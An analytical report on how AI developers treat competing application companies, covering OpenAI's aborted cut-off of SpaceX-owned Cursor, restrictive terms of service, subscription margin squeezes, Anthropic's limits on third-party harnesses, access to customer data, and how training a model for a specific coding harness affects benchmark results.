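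OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service, because of its experience with Musk's other companies. It said that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The admission concerned xAI's use of OpenAI's outputs to train Grok, according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), a market research note. Twitter and xAI were both part of SpaceX by August. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor itself of anything, and it praised Cursor's team.

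OpenAI also mentioned safety. It said that as its models became more capable, it had "a new level of accountability" for making sure customers used Astra within its terms. The word "Astra" in the statement linked to a post about critical cyber capabilities.

Musk also had a personal quarrel with OpenAI. He had sued it for $150 billion, and a jury had ruled against him earlier in the year because he filed too late. He replied to the announcement that he "couldn't care less," according to Shah and Kalia's *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder, was more conciliatory, saying that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure" and that the two companies were talking, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026).

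Truell also said OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. Grok 4.5 was available on every Cursor plan, so Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, thought OpenAI had less leverage than it appeared to. Within hours, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said his company would provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor.

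Programmers who wanted to keep using OpenAI's models in Cursor would have had two options. They could enter their own API keys, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) listed many features that would not work with a key, including autocomplete, automatic model selection and background agents. They could also install OpenAI's Codex extension, but Cursor would then have been little more than a place to run its competitor's product.

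The cut-off never happened. OpenAI extended the deadline on November 12 and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on December 2. The program, by then renamed Grok Build, now offers every GPT-6 model, including the Astra models OpenAI had said in August it would withhold. Constantin reported that OpenAI said the two teams had made "important technical progress" that allowed it to keep supplying its models. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement what the progress was or how the agreement's stronger protections would work.

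### What the cases suggest about motives

The last column of the table is a judgement from the evidence above.

| Case | Reason given | Outcome | Motive that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Windsurf, June 2025 | Scarce computing power; OpenAI's planned purchase | Anthropic resumed direct supply in July 2025, after Cognition bought Windsurf | The expected change of owner, made more pressing by the shortage |
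| Anthropic and OpenAI, August 2025 | OpenAI used Claude to test GPT-5 | OpenAI's later models matched Anthropic's | Denying help to a competing laboratory |
| Anthropic and xAI, January 2026 | Competing use, in Brookings' account | SpaceX released Grok 4.5 with Cursor in July 2026 | Denying help to a competing laboratory |
| OpenAI and Cursor, August 2026 | Distrust of Musk's companies; accountability for Astra | OpenAI extended the deadline, then signed a new agreement on December 2 | Fear of distillation after a change of owner |

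Fear of distillation, in which a laboratory copies some of a model's abilities by training on its answers, explains the Cursor case well. The laboratory doesn't need to see the model's parameters or original training data. IDC points out that Cursor would produce a very large number of these answers, covering all kinds of programming work from writing code to reviewing it. Records of an agent at work are especially useful for training because they contain the programmer's request, each file the agent opened, each change it made, and often a test result showing whether the change worked. After August 14, the company that held such records also trained Grok. The new agreement fits this explanation too, since it added protections on outputs.

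IDC also saw a commercial gain for OpenAI. Cursor's harness was one of the best alternatives to Codex for people who wanted to use OpenAI's models, so removing the models would have sent some of those people to Codex. This would be foreclosure, and the 5% figure doesn't rule it out. Programmers who chose OpenAI's models when Cursor offered many others probably cared about them more than most, so a large share might have followed the models to Codex. But they were few, so the effect on Cursor would have been small. OpenAI would also have kept the revenue from anyone who stayed in Cursor with their own key.

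Anthropic's behaviour towards Musk's companies is harder to explain by fear of distillation. In January it blocked xAI from using Claude through Cursor. By August Cursor and xAI had the same owner, which made the risk greater, yet Anthropic offered to supply more. IDC suggests that Anthropic did so partly because it needed SpaceX's computing power. Under agreements signed in May 2026, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to SpaceX's filing as quoted by Summarised Essays. That comes to about $45 billion. Anthropic may also have seen a chance to win the business that OpenAI was giving up. Either way, it seems to have weighed the risk of helping a competitor against what it would lose by refusing.

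Outsiders will usually struggle to tell these motives apart, because a change of owner raises them all at once. When a rival laboratory buys an application company, the supplier has three reasons to stop selling: the application gets a richer backer, the laboratory gets a source of training data, and the supplier has to trust a competitor to police misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI also have their own coding products, so either could expect to gain some customers by cutting off a coding application, whatever its reason for doing so.

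The most useful evidence of why a developer cuts off a rival is private, such as how many users it expects to move to its own product and any signs in its logs that a customer is collecting outputs for training. Even a developer that mainly wants to weaken a competitor has good reason to talk about security and broken contracts, because customers will find this less alarming. A developer may also threaten a cut-off to bargain. The December agreement is consistent with OpenAI having worried about its outputs and SpaceX having met its concerns, but also with OpenAI having used the deadline to get better terms.

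The evidence of foreclosure would be stronger if a developer with plenty of spare capacity cut off an independent application company that had no competing model and no owner that trained one. This didn't happen in any of these four cases. A developer could still harm such a company less visibly, for example by giving its own product new models first or by serving the company's requests more slowly.

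### What the standard terms forbid

All three developers restrict competing use in their standard terms, but the clauses Brookings quoted in March 2026 differ a good deal in scope. Anthropic forbids customers "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models," unless it expressly approves. Google bars developers from using its services, such as the Gemini API, "to develop models that compete with the Services." OpenAI forbids using its models' output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI."

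If a company that trains no models builds a contract-checking program on Claude, Anthropic could argue that the company has broken its terms, since Anthropic sells legal tools too. If the company uses Gemini or GPT instead, the quoted clauses don't apply, even if Google or OpenAI sells a similar program. On the wording Brookings quotes, only Anthropic has an explicit policy that allows it to disconnect competing applications, although Brookings writes that each of the major developers has one.

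The Google and OpenAI clauses also differ. Google restricts the use of its service, while OpenAI restricts what customers do with the output. If a laboratory runs GPT on a set of problems only to see how its own model compares, it has used the service while developing a competing model, which Google's wording would seem to cover. Whether it has used the output "to develop" the model is more debatable. The case is clearer when a laboratory's engineers use a coding agent to write their training software, because the code is output that helps to produce the model. Taken literally, all three clauses forbid this.

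Anthropic's broader clause makes customers that compete with it depend on its approval or tolerance, though it doesn't mean that Anthropic cuts off more applications. Large customers can negotiate contracts that replace the standard terms, but these may give the developer other grounds for ending supply. OpenAI, for example, could cut off Cursor because its owner had changed, without showing that Cursor had broken any rule. A later section covers how far the law limits such refusals.

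### The argument for keeping the best model

A developer could also keep its newest and best model for its own products and still sell its other models to everyone. In July 2026 the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz argued in Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* that this might soon make sense.

Kantrowitz's argument depends on how many developers have the best models. If one or two have a long lead, they should sell their models at a high mark-up. If several have equally good models, competition will push model prices down, and they should focus on building the best products they can. Kantrowitz thought OpenAI and Anthropic were in between, with a narrow lead over as many as five other developers. A company in that position can't charge a high mark-up for long, but its best model may still let it build products that competitors using older models can't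 match. He expected the developers to end up competing with their customers anyway, and saw established software companies as easy targets because of their old products and rigid organisations.

Withholding only the best model is easier to justify than cutting a rival off, because the developer still earns something from selling the older one. In the invented example of the diversion test, the developer earns a monthly margin of $20 on a rival's user and $50 on its own, so refusing to sell at all raises its profit only if the diversion ratio is above 40%. If it instead sells the rival last year's model and earns $12 a month on each user who stays there, the break-even ratio falls to 21%. For example, if 25 of 100 users move, the developer makes $1,250 a month on its own product and $900 from the other 75. The total of $2,150 is slightly more than the $2,000 it would earn by selling the rival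 its best model.

This gain disappears if the rival can get a better model elsewhere. Suppose 30 of the 75 remaining users choose another developer's model because it is better than the first developer's model from last year. The first developer then earns $12 on only 45 users, or $540, and its total falls to $1,790, which is less than it would have earned by selling its best model.

This outcome is likely in the market Kantrowitz himself described, where developers compete with Chinese open-weight models and with Google, Meta and SpaceX, which he thought cared less about profit. A developer whose model is much better than these can charge more for it through the API. The strategy therefore works best when the lead is large enough for users to notice but too small or too brief to support a high price, and a developer can't count on staying in that position.

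Kantrowitz conceded that the strategy would probably "demolish" the developers' API revenue, which would worry investors as the companies prepared to go public. The loss may be smaller than that if customers keep buying the older models, but large customers would have reason to look for another supplier once they learned they would always be a generation behind. He also reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had rejected the idea that week, saying that he wanted to put OpenAI's best AI "in everyone's hands" and that the concentration of power was terrifying.

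A promise of this kind is easy to make, and a month later OpenAI said that Cursor would not get Astra. But the refusal applied only to Cursor, and OpenAI gave reasons specific to Cursor's owner. In December it agreed to supply Astra to Cursor, and said that the agreement would bring the Astra models to more developers and businesses. OpenAI has therefore not adopted the strategy that Kantrowitz described. A developer could instead put each new model in its own product a few weeks before offering it through the API. This would be easier to defend, and could achieve some of the same effect with very little loss of API revenue.

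### Models held back for safety

Developers also restrict models they consider dangerous. Anthropic did this with its Mythos models, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws can help attackers exploit them as well as help people fix them. Claude Mythos 5 had a list price in July 2026, so Anthropic was selling it to at least some customers rather than keeping it only for its own products.

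A developer may refuse to sell a model to an application company because it is worried about hackers or because it is worried about competition. The effect on the company is the same, but who does get access should indicate the reason. A developer concerned with safety would choose customers by how well it can check their identity and their use of the model, and would accept a competitor that met its conditions. It would also limit its own products, and widen access as its safeguards improved. The safety explanation would be much less convincing if the developer put a model it called dangerous in its own mass-market application while refusing to sell it to competing applications.

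Even then it might be partly true. In its own product, a developer controls the harness and can see who each user is, what they ask for and which commands the agent runs. When requests come through another company's software, the developer may see only that company's account and has to rely on the company to notice misuse. OpenAI's custom contracts with large partners are partly a response to this problem. A developer could require the application company to pass on information about its users, but that would give the developer a detailed view of a competitor's customers, and the application company might reasonably refuse.

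## How do prices and customer data favour the developer's own product?

A developer can put a rival at a disadvantage while still selling it the developer's best model, by offering the public the same model more cheaply in its own product. The developer may also learn from the rival's purchases what customers want. The price difference is easier to study because developers publish most of their prices.

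### The margin squeeze

An application company pays the API price for tokens, while the developer pays only for the computing power to produce them. In a hypothetical example, a programmer pays $20 a month for a coding program and each month uses tokens that cost $30 at API prices and $12 to produce. An application company selling the program would lose $10 a month on this customer, while the developer would make $8.

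Economists call this a margin squeeze. The gap between the price of the input and the price of the finished product is too small for a rival to make a profit. To test for one, they ask whether the developer's own product would lose money if the developer had to pay the API price. Here the product would lose $10, so it fails the test. The developer could pass by raising the subscription to $30 or cutting the API price of those tokens to $20. If support costs another $4 per user, the subscription would have to be $34 or the API price $16. A later section covers the law on margin squeezes.

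The test assumes a rival as efficient as the developer's own product. A more efficient rival can survive a squeeze. If its harness did the same work with $15 of tokens, it would make $5 on the $20 subscription before other costs.

A squeeze can also fail the diversion test. The developer earns $18 a month on the tokens the application company buys for this programmer but only $8 from its own subscriber, so it would earn $10 a month less on each user it drew away, for as long as investors kept covering the application company's losses.

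A developer might still charge a low flat price for an innocent reason. Few people would buy $30 of tokens if they had to pay for each one. If our programmer would have bought only $10 worth, the developer would have made $6 through the API, so the subscription is the better deal for both of them. A less innocent reason would be to accept lower profits now to win programmers before they settle on another company's software. We can't tell from prices alone which explanation is right, because either one would lead the developer to price the subscription far below the API.

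The developer can still lose money on heavy users. Suppose one uses three times as much, or $90 of tokens at API prices. Serving this user costs the developer $36, so it loses $16 on the $20 plan. It breaks even on someone who uses $50 of tokens, so it could avoid losses by setting the plan's limit there. An application company charging the same $20 would have to set its limit at $20 of tokens. The developer can therefore offer two and a half times as much use for the same price, but it can't afford to offer unlimited use.

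### What real subscriptions are worth

At the end of October 2026, Anthropic renamed its two larger plans for individuals. Max 5x, at $100 a month, became Max, and Max 20x, at $200, became Ultra, with no change in prices or weekly limits, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). Max subscribers get five times as much weekly use as Pro subscribers, and Ultra subscribers get ten times as much as Pro, according to Anthropic's *Plans & pricing*. Max also has a five-hour usage limit, which Anthropic has dropped for Ultra subscribers with verified accounts.

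Anthropic describes these limits as multiples of each other, so users have had to work out how many tokens each one allows. Botfarm's *The True Price of a Claude Max Weekly Limit (in API Dollars)* measured the two larger plans before the names changed. The programmer Simon Willison simply added up his own use. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* (2026), he described himself as a "moderately heavy user" who paid $100 a month each for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute* summarised a Forbes report on Cursor that gave the highest estimate.

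| Estimate | Plan | Monthly price | Use at API prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willison, actual use over 30 days | Claude Code (Max) | $100 | $1,200 |
| Willison, actual use over 30 days | Codex (Pro) | $100 | $980 |
| Botfarm, everything the limit allows | Max 5x | $100 | $2,250 |
| Botfarm, everything the limit allows | Max 20x | $200 | $4,730 |
| Forbes's source, everything the plan allows | Max 20x | $200 | $5,000 |

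All of these subscriptions would fail the test by a wide margin. An application company that bought tokens at list price and sold Willison the same service for $200 would have lost nearly $2,000 on him in a month.

Alderson's *No, it doesn't cost Anthropic $5k per Claude Code user* argues that Forbes's source for the $5,000 figure confused API prices with costs, and Botfarm's measurement at API prices supports this. Forbes presented the figure as the computing power that a subscriber could consume, which would mean that Anthropic was losing up to $4,800 a month on its heaviest users. To estimate the real cost, Alderson looked at the many companies that compete to sell access to large open-weight models, which charged about a tenth of what Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.6. If those prices cover the companies' costs, and if Opus is of a similar size, then Anthropic spends about $500 a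 month on its heaviest user and loses $300.

Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, so the second condition is a guess. But Alderson's conclusion about ordinary users doesn't depend much on it. He quoted Anthropic's data, which put the average Claude Code user at about $6 a day at API prices, or $180 a month. Serving that user would cost $18 at his estimate, or $36 if the true cost were twice as high. Both are well below the $100 price of Max, though $36 is more than a Pro subscriber pays. An application company paying API prices and charging $100 would lose $80 on that user.

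Large businesses no longer get such a discount. Anthropic used to sell them seats at $40 or $200 a month with use included. According to Forrester's *Anthropic's Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers*, it now charges a small fee per seat and bills tokens separately. Forrester argues that flat seats were profitable only while most employees used a small part of what their employer had bought, and that agents and automated scripts use far more than people do. Willison found that by April 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI charged enterprise customers the list API price for their coding agents. An application company that buys at list price can match that offer, so there is little or no squeeze on these sales.

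Flat plans are also a small part of Anthropic's revenue. In the first half of 2026, metered use brought in $13.1 billion and subscriptions, including team and enterprise plans, brought in $3.2 billion, according to Wallstreetcn's article on Anthropic's prospectus, *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026). But subscribers get many more tokens per dollar, so their share of use is probably larger than their share of revenue. Individual programmers also matter to application companies because they often bring the tools they like to their employers.

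### What happened to Cursor's prices

Cursor at first absorbed much of the difference. Before June 2025, its $20 Pro plan limited the number of requests, whatever each one cost. It then switched to a limit based on API prices. Under the new limit, $20 bought about 225 requests to Claude Sonnet 4, or nine cents each, according to a report carried by the job-search site Simplify. Some users ran out after a few prompts and faced unexpected charges. Cursor's chief executive apologised for explaining the change badly and offered refunds for such charges between June 16 and July 4.

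MBI Deep Dives' *Cursor's Conundrum* pointed out that the change came a few weeks after Anthropic introduced "priority tiers." These required companies to pay up front for a guaranteed flow of tokens, and they raised the cost of storing text that a harness uses repeatedly. The timing suggests that Cursor was passing higher costs on to its customers. It may have needed to change its pricing anyway, because an agent that opens files and runs tests uses far more tokens per request than a program that answers one question.

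The Decoder, citing the Forbes article, reported that by early 2026 Cursor was losing money on individual subscribers but making a profit on business plans. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* put Cursor's overall gross margin at about minus 20% at the time of the purchase, meaning it spent about $1.20 on models and other direct costs for each dollar of sales.

Cursor's negative margins don't prove that its suppliers were squeezing it, because it could afford to sell below cost in order to grow. It had raised $2.3 billion in one funding round, and its annual revenue rose from $100 million at the start of 2025 to more than $2 billion. But it lost money in the part of the market where Anthropic and OpenAI sold heavily discounted flat-rate subscriptions, and made money from businesses, which both developers were moving to API prices. We would expect this pattern if those subscriptions were holding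 down what Cursor could charge.

Cursor responded by training cheaper models of its own and charging by the token for other developers' models. This removes the loss, but customers pay more than Claude Code subscribers do. Some customers accept this. Pike reported in *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents* that Cursor marked up API prices for cloud agents, but that his team still mainly used Cursor's agents at first. He considered its cloud harness "quite a bit more mature" than those of Claude Code and Codex.

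### Subscriptions in other companies' harnesses

A programmer could avoid the higher price by using a Claude subscription inside another company's harness. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, made this possible by sending Anthropic's servers the same identifying data that Claude Code sends. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked the practice, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses*. Anthropic's filters also banned some users' accounts by mistake, and the company said it was reversing those bans.

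Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Claude Code, gave a technical reason, saying that other harnesses caused bugs and unusual patterns of use that Anthropic couldn't diagnose, and that users then blamed Claude. This can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic accepts requests from the same harnesses when the user pays by the token, and those requests would cause the same bugs.

In April, Anthropic emailed subscribers that they would have to pay separately to use other harnesses, starting with OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, according to a subscriber who posted the email on the forum Hacker News under the heading *Tell HN*. Its reason was more financial than the one it had given earlier. Anthropic said it had not built its subscriptions for the way these tools use them, as TechDefused's *Anthropic cuts off Claude Code subscribers from third-party AI agents* reported. OpenClaw's creator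 replied that the timing was no coincidence.

The cost argument has some force even though every plan has a limit, because a flat price works when most subscribers use much less than their limit, as they do now. In our invented example, ten subscribers who each use $30 of tokens earn the developer $80 a month. If all ten ran agents overnight until they reached a $50 limit, the developer would earn nothing and would have to cut everyone's limit or raise the price. One sympathetic programmer quoted by VentureBeat called the January block "the gentlest it could've been," since Anthropic could have closed the accounts or billed their owners at API prices.

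Critics thought Anthropic was putting its own interests ahead of its customers'. David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, called the block "very customer hostile." Junaid (2026), in *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps*, preferred OpenCode to Claude Code, objected that the lower price came only with the worse program, and argued that Anthropic had less reason to improve Claude Code while subscribers had no choice. Claude Code can also run for hours unattended, and programmers had made a plug-in that kept it repeating a task until the tests passed. A developer worried only about cost could limit such use in every harness, including its own.

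Google was stricter than Anthropic, and OpenAI was more lenient. Falcao reports in *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown* that in February Google restricted, without warning, the accounts of subscribers who had connected Gemini to OpenClaw. In *Please stop banning paid Antigravity subscribers for using OpenClaw (Error 403)*, a paying user on Google's forum asked for ordinary rate limits instead of bans. OpenAI made agreements with OpenCode and two similar projects to let people use Codex subscriptions in them. OpenAI's costs are presumably of the same kind as Anthropic's, so it could have made the same argument. But Codex was not yet among the three leading coding tools at the start of 2026, and Anthropic had more sales of its own to protect.

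Anthropic's policy has since changed several times. In May it announced a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200 for outside programs, to be spent at API prices, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions*. Anthropic paused the plan on June 15, the day it was due to begin. According to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), use through third-party apps and its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, still counts towards the subscription's limits. Yet in July Junaid saw a warning in another agent, Pi, that such use would cost extra. Anthropic may treat programs that run its own software differently from those that replace its harness, but it hasn't made the distinction clear.

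Anthropic's rules for companies are clearer. Its *Legal and compliance* forbids other companies from offering a Claude login in their own applications or sending requests through their users' Pro, Max or Ultra plans. A company may include Claude Code, unmodified, in its product if each user signs in and pays Anthropic or a cloud provider directly. The company can't resell the tokens or add a mark-up. Anthropic keeps the customer's payment and control of the harness, while the other company supplies the place where Claude Code runs.

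Since October 2026 Max subscribers have also received $100 a month in API credits, and Ultra subscribers $200. Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans* says these cover any available model on Anthropic's own API but not ordinary use of Claude Code. If a programmer can spend the credits through a key in another company's harness, they narrow the price gap a little. But they also make Claude Code harder to undercut, because someone who already spends $100 a month on Claude's API could move that spending to a Max plan and get Claude Code at no extra cost.

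### What the supplier can see

An application company has to send information to the developer whose model it uses. The developer's billing system records at least how many tokens each customer buys, which models it chooses and how fast its use is growing. The requests themselves contain the user's question and code, along with the instructions and tool descriptions that the application company wrote for its harness. Those instructions are some of the company's most valuable work, and its main supplier's computers process them with every request.

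Anthropic, OpenAI and Google promise in their standard business terms not to train models on customers' content by default. OpenAI adopted this default in March 2023. Before then, it had used prompts from API customers to help train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A developer can still use its sales figures to choose its next product without breaking this promise, because that requires neither training a model nor reading customers' prompts.

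Developers also keep some content for a time. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that customers of its Fable models must by default let it keep data for 30 days for safety monitoring. Some eligible customers can avoid this, and Anthropic is preparing a system to run the checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Keeping data for this purpose is reasonable, because a developer can't detect misuse spread over many requests if it deletes each one immediately. But the application company has to trust that staff who plan competing products won't see the data kept for the safety team.

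Customers who buy through a cloud company usually reveal less to the developer, because the cloud company handles the account and keeps their content separate. Wallstreetcn reported that about 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But an application company that buys this way may only be changing which competitor sees its data, because Google and Microsoft also sell coding tools.

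No public evidence shows that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google used one customer's confidential content to design a competing product. Any such evidence would be in internal messages and access logs, where outsiders would have trouble finding it. It is more plausible that developers use aggregate usage data. Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 sorted a sample of the company's API traffic by type of work, using a method meant to keep individual customers' content private. Coding was the largest use, and anyone at the company could read that in the report.

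Developers could have learned this much from the newspapers, since Cursor's revenue was widely reported. Private data would be more useful for details, such as which features people use every day, where agents tend to fail and which industries are just starting to buy. The advantage is probably greatest in markets still too small for outsiders to notice. In coding, Anthropic could have learned what programmers wanted from its own staff instead of from customer data, since Claude Code began as an internal tool, according to Dario Amodei.

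### Early access

A developer knows what its next model can do months before its customers do, so it can prepare its own product for the release. It can also launch the model there first. In September 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming, in its own Codex products about a week before adding it to the API. A week is too short to ruin a rival, but many programmers try a new model as soon as it comes out, and for that week they could do so only in OpenAI's software.

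Anthropic gave its own products less of a head start with its latest release, Claude Fable 5.2. It sells the model to subscribers, through its API and through three cloud companies, and offers a faster version in both Claude Code and the API. The API price is $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than for Fable 5.1, which also reduces the pressure on the profit margins of companies that resell it.

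Features are easier to keep exclusive than models. Max and Ultra subscribers get early access to advanced Claude features and priority when traffic is high. Their subscriptions also include Claude Code, along with an agent for scientific work, a version of Claude for Microsoft 365, and tools for making slides and documents. A company that sells only a coding program has to persuade people to buy it in addition to this bundle or instead of it. The bundle also makes the margin squeeze harder to measure, because nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the $100 subscription price is for Claude Code.

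### Lessons from Intel and Amazon

Gawer and Henderson (2007), in *Platform Owner Entry and Innovation in Complementary Markets*, studied the same conflict in an older industry by interviewing Intel managers about its dealings with companies whose products worked with its processors. Intel knew that it couldn't make all these products itself, so it needed others to invest in them. But those companies had good reason to fear that Intel would enter their markets and squeeze their profits once they had succeeded.

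Intel tried to reassure other companies by separating the groups that worked to increase demand for processors ("Job 1") from those that were supposed to make money in other markets ("Job 2"). Its research laboratory also developed standard ways to connect devices to a computer and let other companies use the designs royalty-free. The study relies heavily on what insiders said, so it explains Intel's reasoning better than it measures the effect on other companies. An AI developer could do something similar by separating the staff who see application companies' accounts from those who plan its own products.

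Zhu and Liu (2018), in *Competing with Complementors*, tracked more than 160,000 products that independent merchants sold on Amazon's site and Amazon itself did not. Ten months later, Amazon had begun selling about 3% of them. It was more likely to start selling products that were popular and had good customer ratings, and less likely to start selling those that took merchants a lot of effort to sell. After Amazon entered, shipping costs fell and demand rose, so shoppers gained. Small merchants competing with Amazon then tended to offer fewer products on the site.

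Developers have followed a similar pattern, moving first into coding, where their customers had already shown that people would pay. Amazon could have picked the same products using the popularity and ratings visible on its website, so Zhu and Liu's results don't show that it relied on merchants' private data. The study also compared products that Amazon chose to start selling with products it didn't, and the two groups may have differed in ways the data missed.

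The small merchants on Amazon held back, but Cursor's revenue multiplied after Claude Code appeared. The market for coding agents was growing quickly, and Cursor had investors who would fund its losses, while small merchants usually have no such investors.

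## What does a developer gain by training a model for its own harness?

A developer that makes both a model and a harness can fit each to the other. IDC argued in September 2026 that such pairs can perform in ways that separate companies would find hard to match. If so, Cursor would be at a disadvantage to Claude Code when running Claude, even if it paid no more for tokens and received each new model on the same day. Tests from 2026 suggest that the advantage for leading models is usually a few benchmark points, and that an outside harness sometimes does better.

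### The parts of a coding harness

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a program that crashes on dates before 1970. The harness adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions for the model, to the request. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, a guide to a coding model from early 2026, includes a prompt instructing the model to deliver working code rather than just a plan, and not to undo changes it didn't make.

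The harness also sends tool definitions, which list the actions the model can request and the exact form of each request. A tool might read a file, search the code or run a command. mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness from Princeton, has one tool, which runs commands. The version of Claude Code tested in *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had 21 tools. Claude Code resends its system prompt and tool definitions with every step, and *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that they total 16,600 tokens, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent.

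A model can't change a file itself, so it needs a format for describing the change. With string replacement, it quotes the old text exactly and supplies the new text. With a patch, it marks lines to remove with a minus sign and lines to add with a plus sign, and includes some surrounding lines to show where the change belongs. *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz's account of Cursor's own work, reports that OpenAI trains its models on patches and Anthropic trains its own on string replacement.

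The loop that carries out the model's requests also sets limits, such as how long a command may run, that can determine whether the agent succeeds. Li and colleagues describe a task in which Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, started an image-editing command that never finished. One harness stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported the timeout, and Kimi found its mistake and completed the task. Another harness had no time limit for commands, so the agent waited until the 40-minute deadline and failed.

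A long job can produce more text than the model can take in at once. The harness then replaces the older part of the history with a summary, a step called compaction. In one run that Li and colleagues examined, compaction reduced about 834,000 tokens to 7,800 but kept the test scores so far and the approaches the agent had rejected. A summary that left out those approaches might have led the agent to try them again.

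Finally, the harness controls what the agent may do. It can run commands in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, and ask the programmer to approve anything that reaches outside it. *Codex, Behind the Harness* (Kundel, 2026) traces a message through these checks and the rest of OpenAI's harness.

### How a model learns a harness

In reinforcement learning, a developer lets a model attempt many tasks, scores the results, and adjusts the model's parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. To train the model for a particular harness, the developer runs the attempts inside it. In *Polar*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed how to do this without changing the harness. They redirected its requests through a program that passed them to the model and recorded every token the model produced. When the agent finished a task, their system ran tests on the changed code and used the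 result as the score.

The model attempted each task 16 times. Suppose four of its 16 attempts at the date bug pass the tests and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure is 0.25 below. The training method scales these differences and makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If eight of the failures came from edits in the wrong format, the model quickly becomes less likely to use that format, without being told the rules. It can pick up other habits in the same way, such as when to run the tests. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task.

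Xu and colleagues trained four copies of a small open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, each in a different harness, on 293 practice tasks. They then tested each copy in its own training harness on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems from public projects.

| Harness | Solved before training | Solved after training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | 22.6 |
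| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | 4.8 |
| Qwen Code, Alibaba's own harness | 34.6% | 35.2% | 0.6 |
| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% | 6.2 |

The model gained most in Codex, probably because Codex's tool formats were unfamiliar to it, as Xu and colleagues suggest. Much of that gain came from recovering an ability it already had. Even after training in Codex, it solved fewer problems there than it had in Qwen Code before the training.

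OpenAI trains its models in a similar way. In February 2026, OpenAI engineer Gabriel Chua wrote that Codex models are "trained in the presence of the harness," and that OpenAI also shapes the harness around the model. Willison (2026), who quoted him, had not seen an OpenAI insider acknowledge this before. OpenAI had already recommended GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only for coding in Codex or similar harnesses, and said it had trained the model to keep working through compaction.

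The measured benefit of OpenAI's special coding models was sometimes small. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 64% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work done by typing commands, compared with 62.2% for the ordinary GPT-5.2. Willison wasn't sure how much difference 1.8 points would make in practice.

### Why the same model can do worse elsewhere

A model can usually write in an editing format it wasn't trained on, but Heule and Katz found that it makes more mistakes and uses more reasoning tokens. For example, a model trained on patches might leave plus signs in the replacement text, and the harness would write them into the program. The failed edit also stays in the history, where it takes up space and can mislead the model later.

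Changing harnesses can cause problems beyond editing. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes models that came to depend on the order in which their training harness presented the history, or on its signals about when to reflect and when to stop. In a harness without those signals, they failed to plan for themselves.

The clearest evidence comes from open-weight models, because researchers can test them before and after they are trained for a harness. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) tested two models that other teams had trained on records of agents working in OpenHands, an open-source harness, and the two models those teams had started from. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified problems each model solved, and the gains are calculated from these scores.

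| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, before | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius's version, after | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |
| Gain | 24.5 | 19.2 | 8.2 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, before | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego's version, after | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| Gain | 23.6 | 21.0 | −10.0 | 29.6 |

Training improved Nebius's model in every harness, but by 18 points more in OpenHands than in mini-SWE-agent. The trained model scored 29 points higher in OpenHands, but the original model already scored 11 points higher there, so the 18-point difference is a better estimate of the harness-specific gain.

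The SWE-Lego model did worse in OpenCode than the model it started from, because OpenCode couldn't read the format of its tool requests. But it gained even more in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands, so most of what it had learned about fixing software carried over. Comparisons with the OpenHands scores are less exact, because Thangarajah and colleagues took several of them from earlier reports rather than running those tests themselves.

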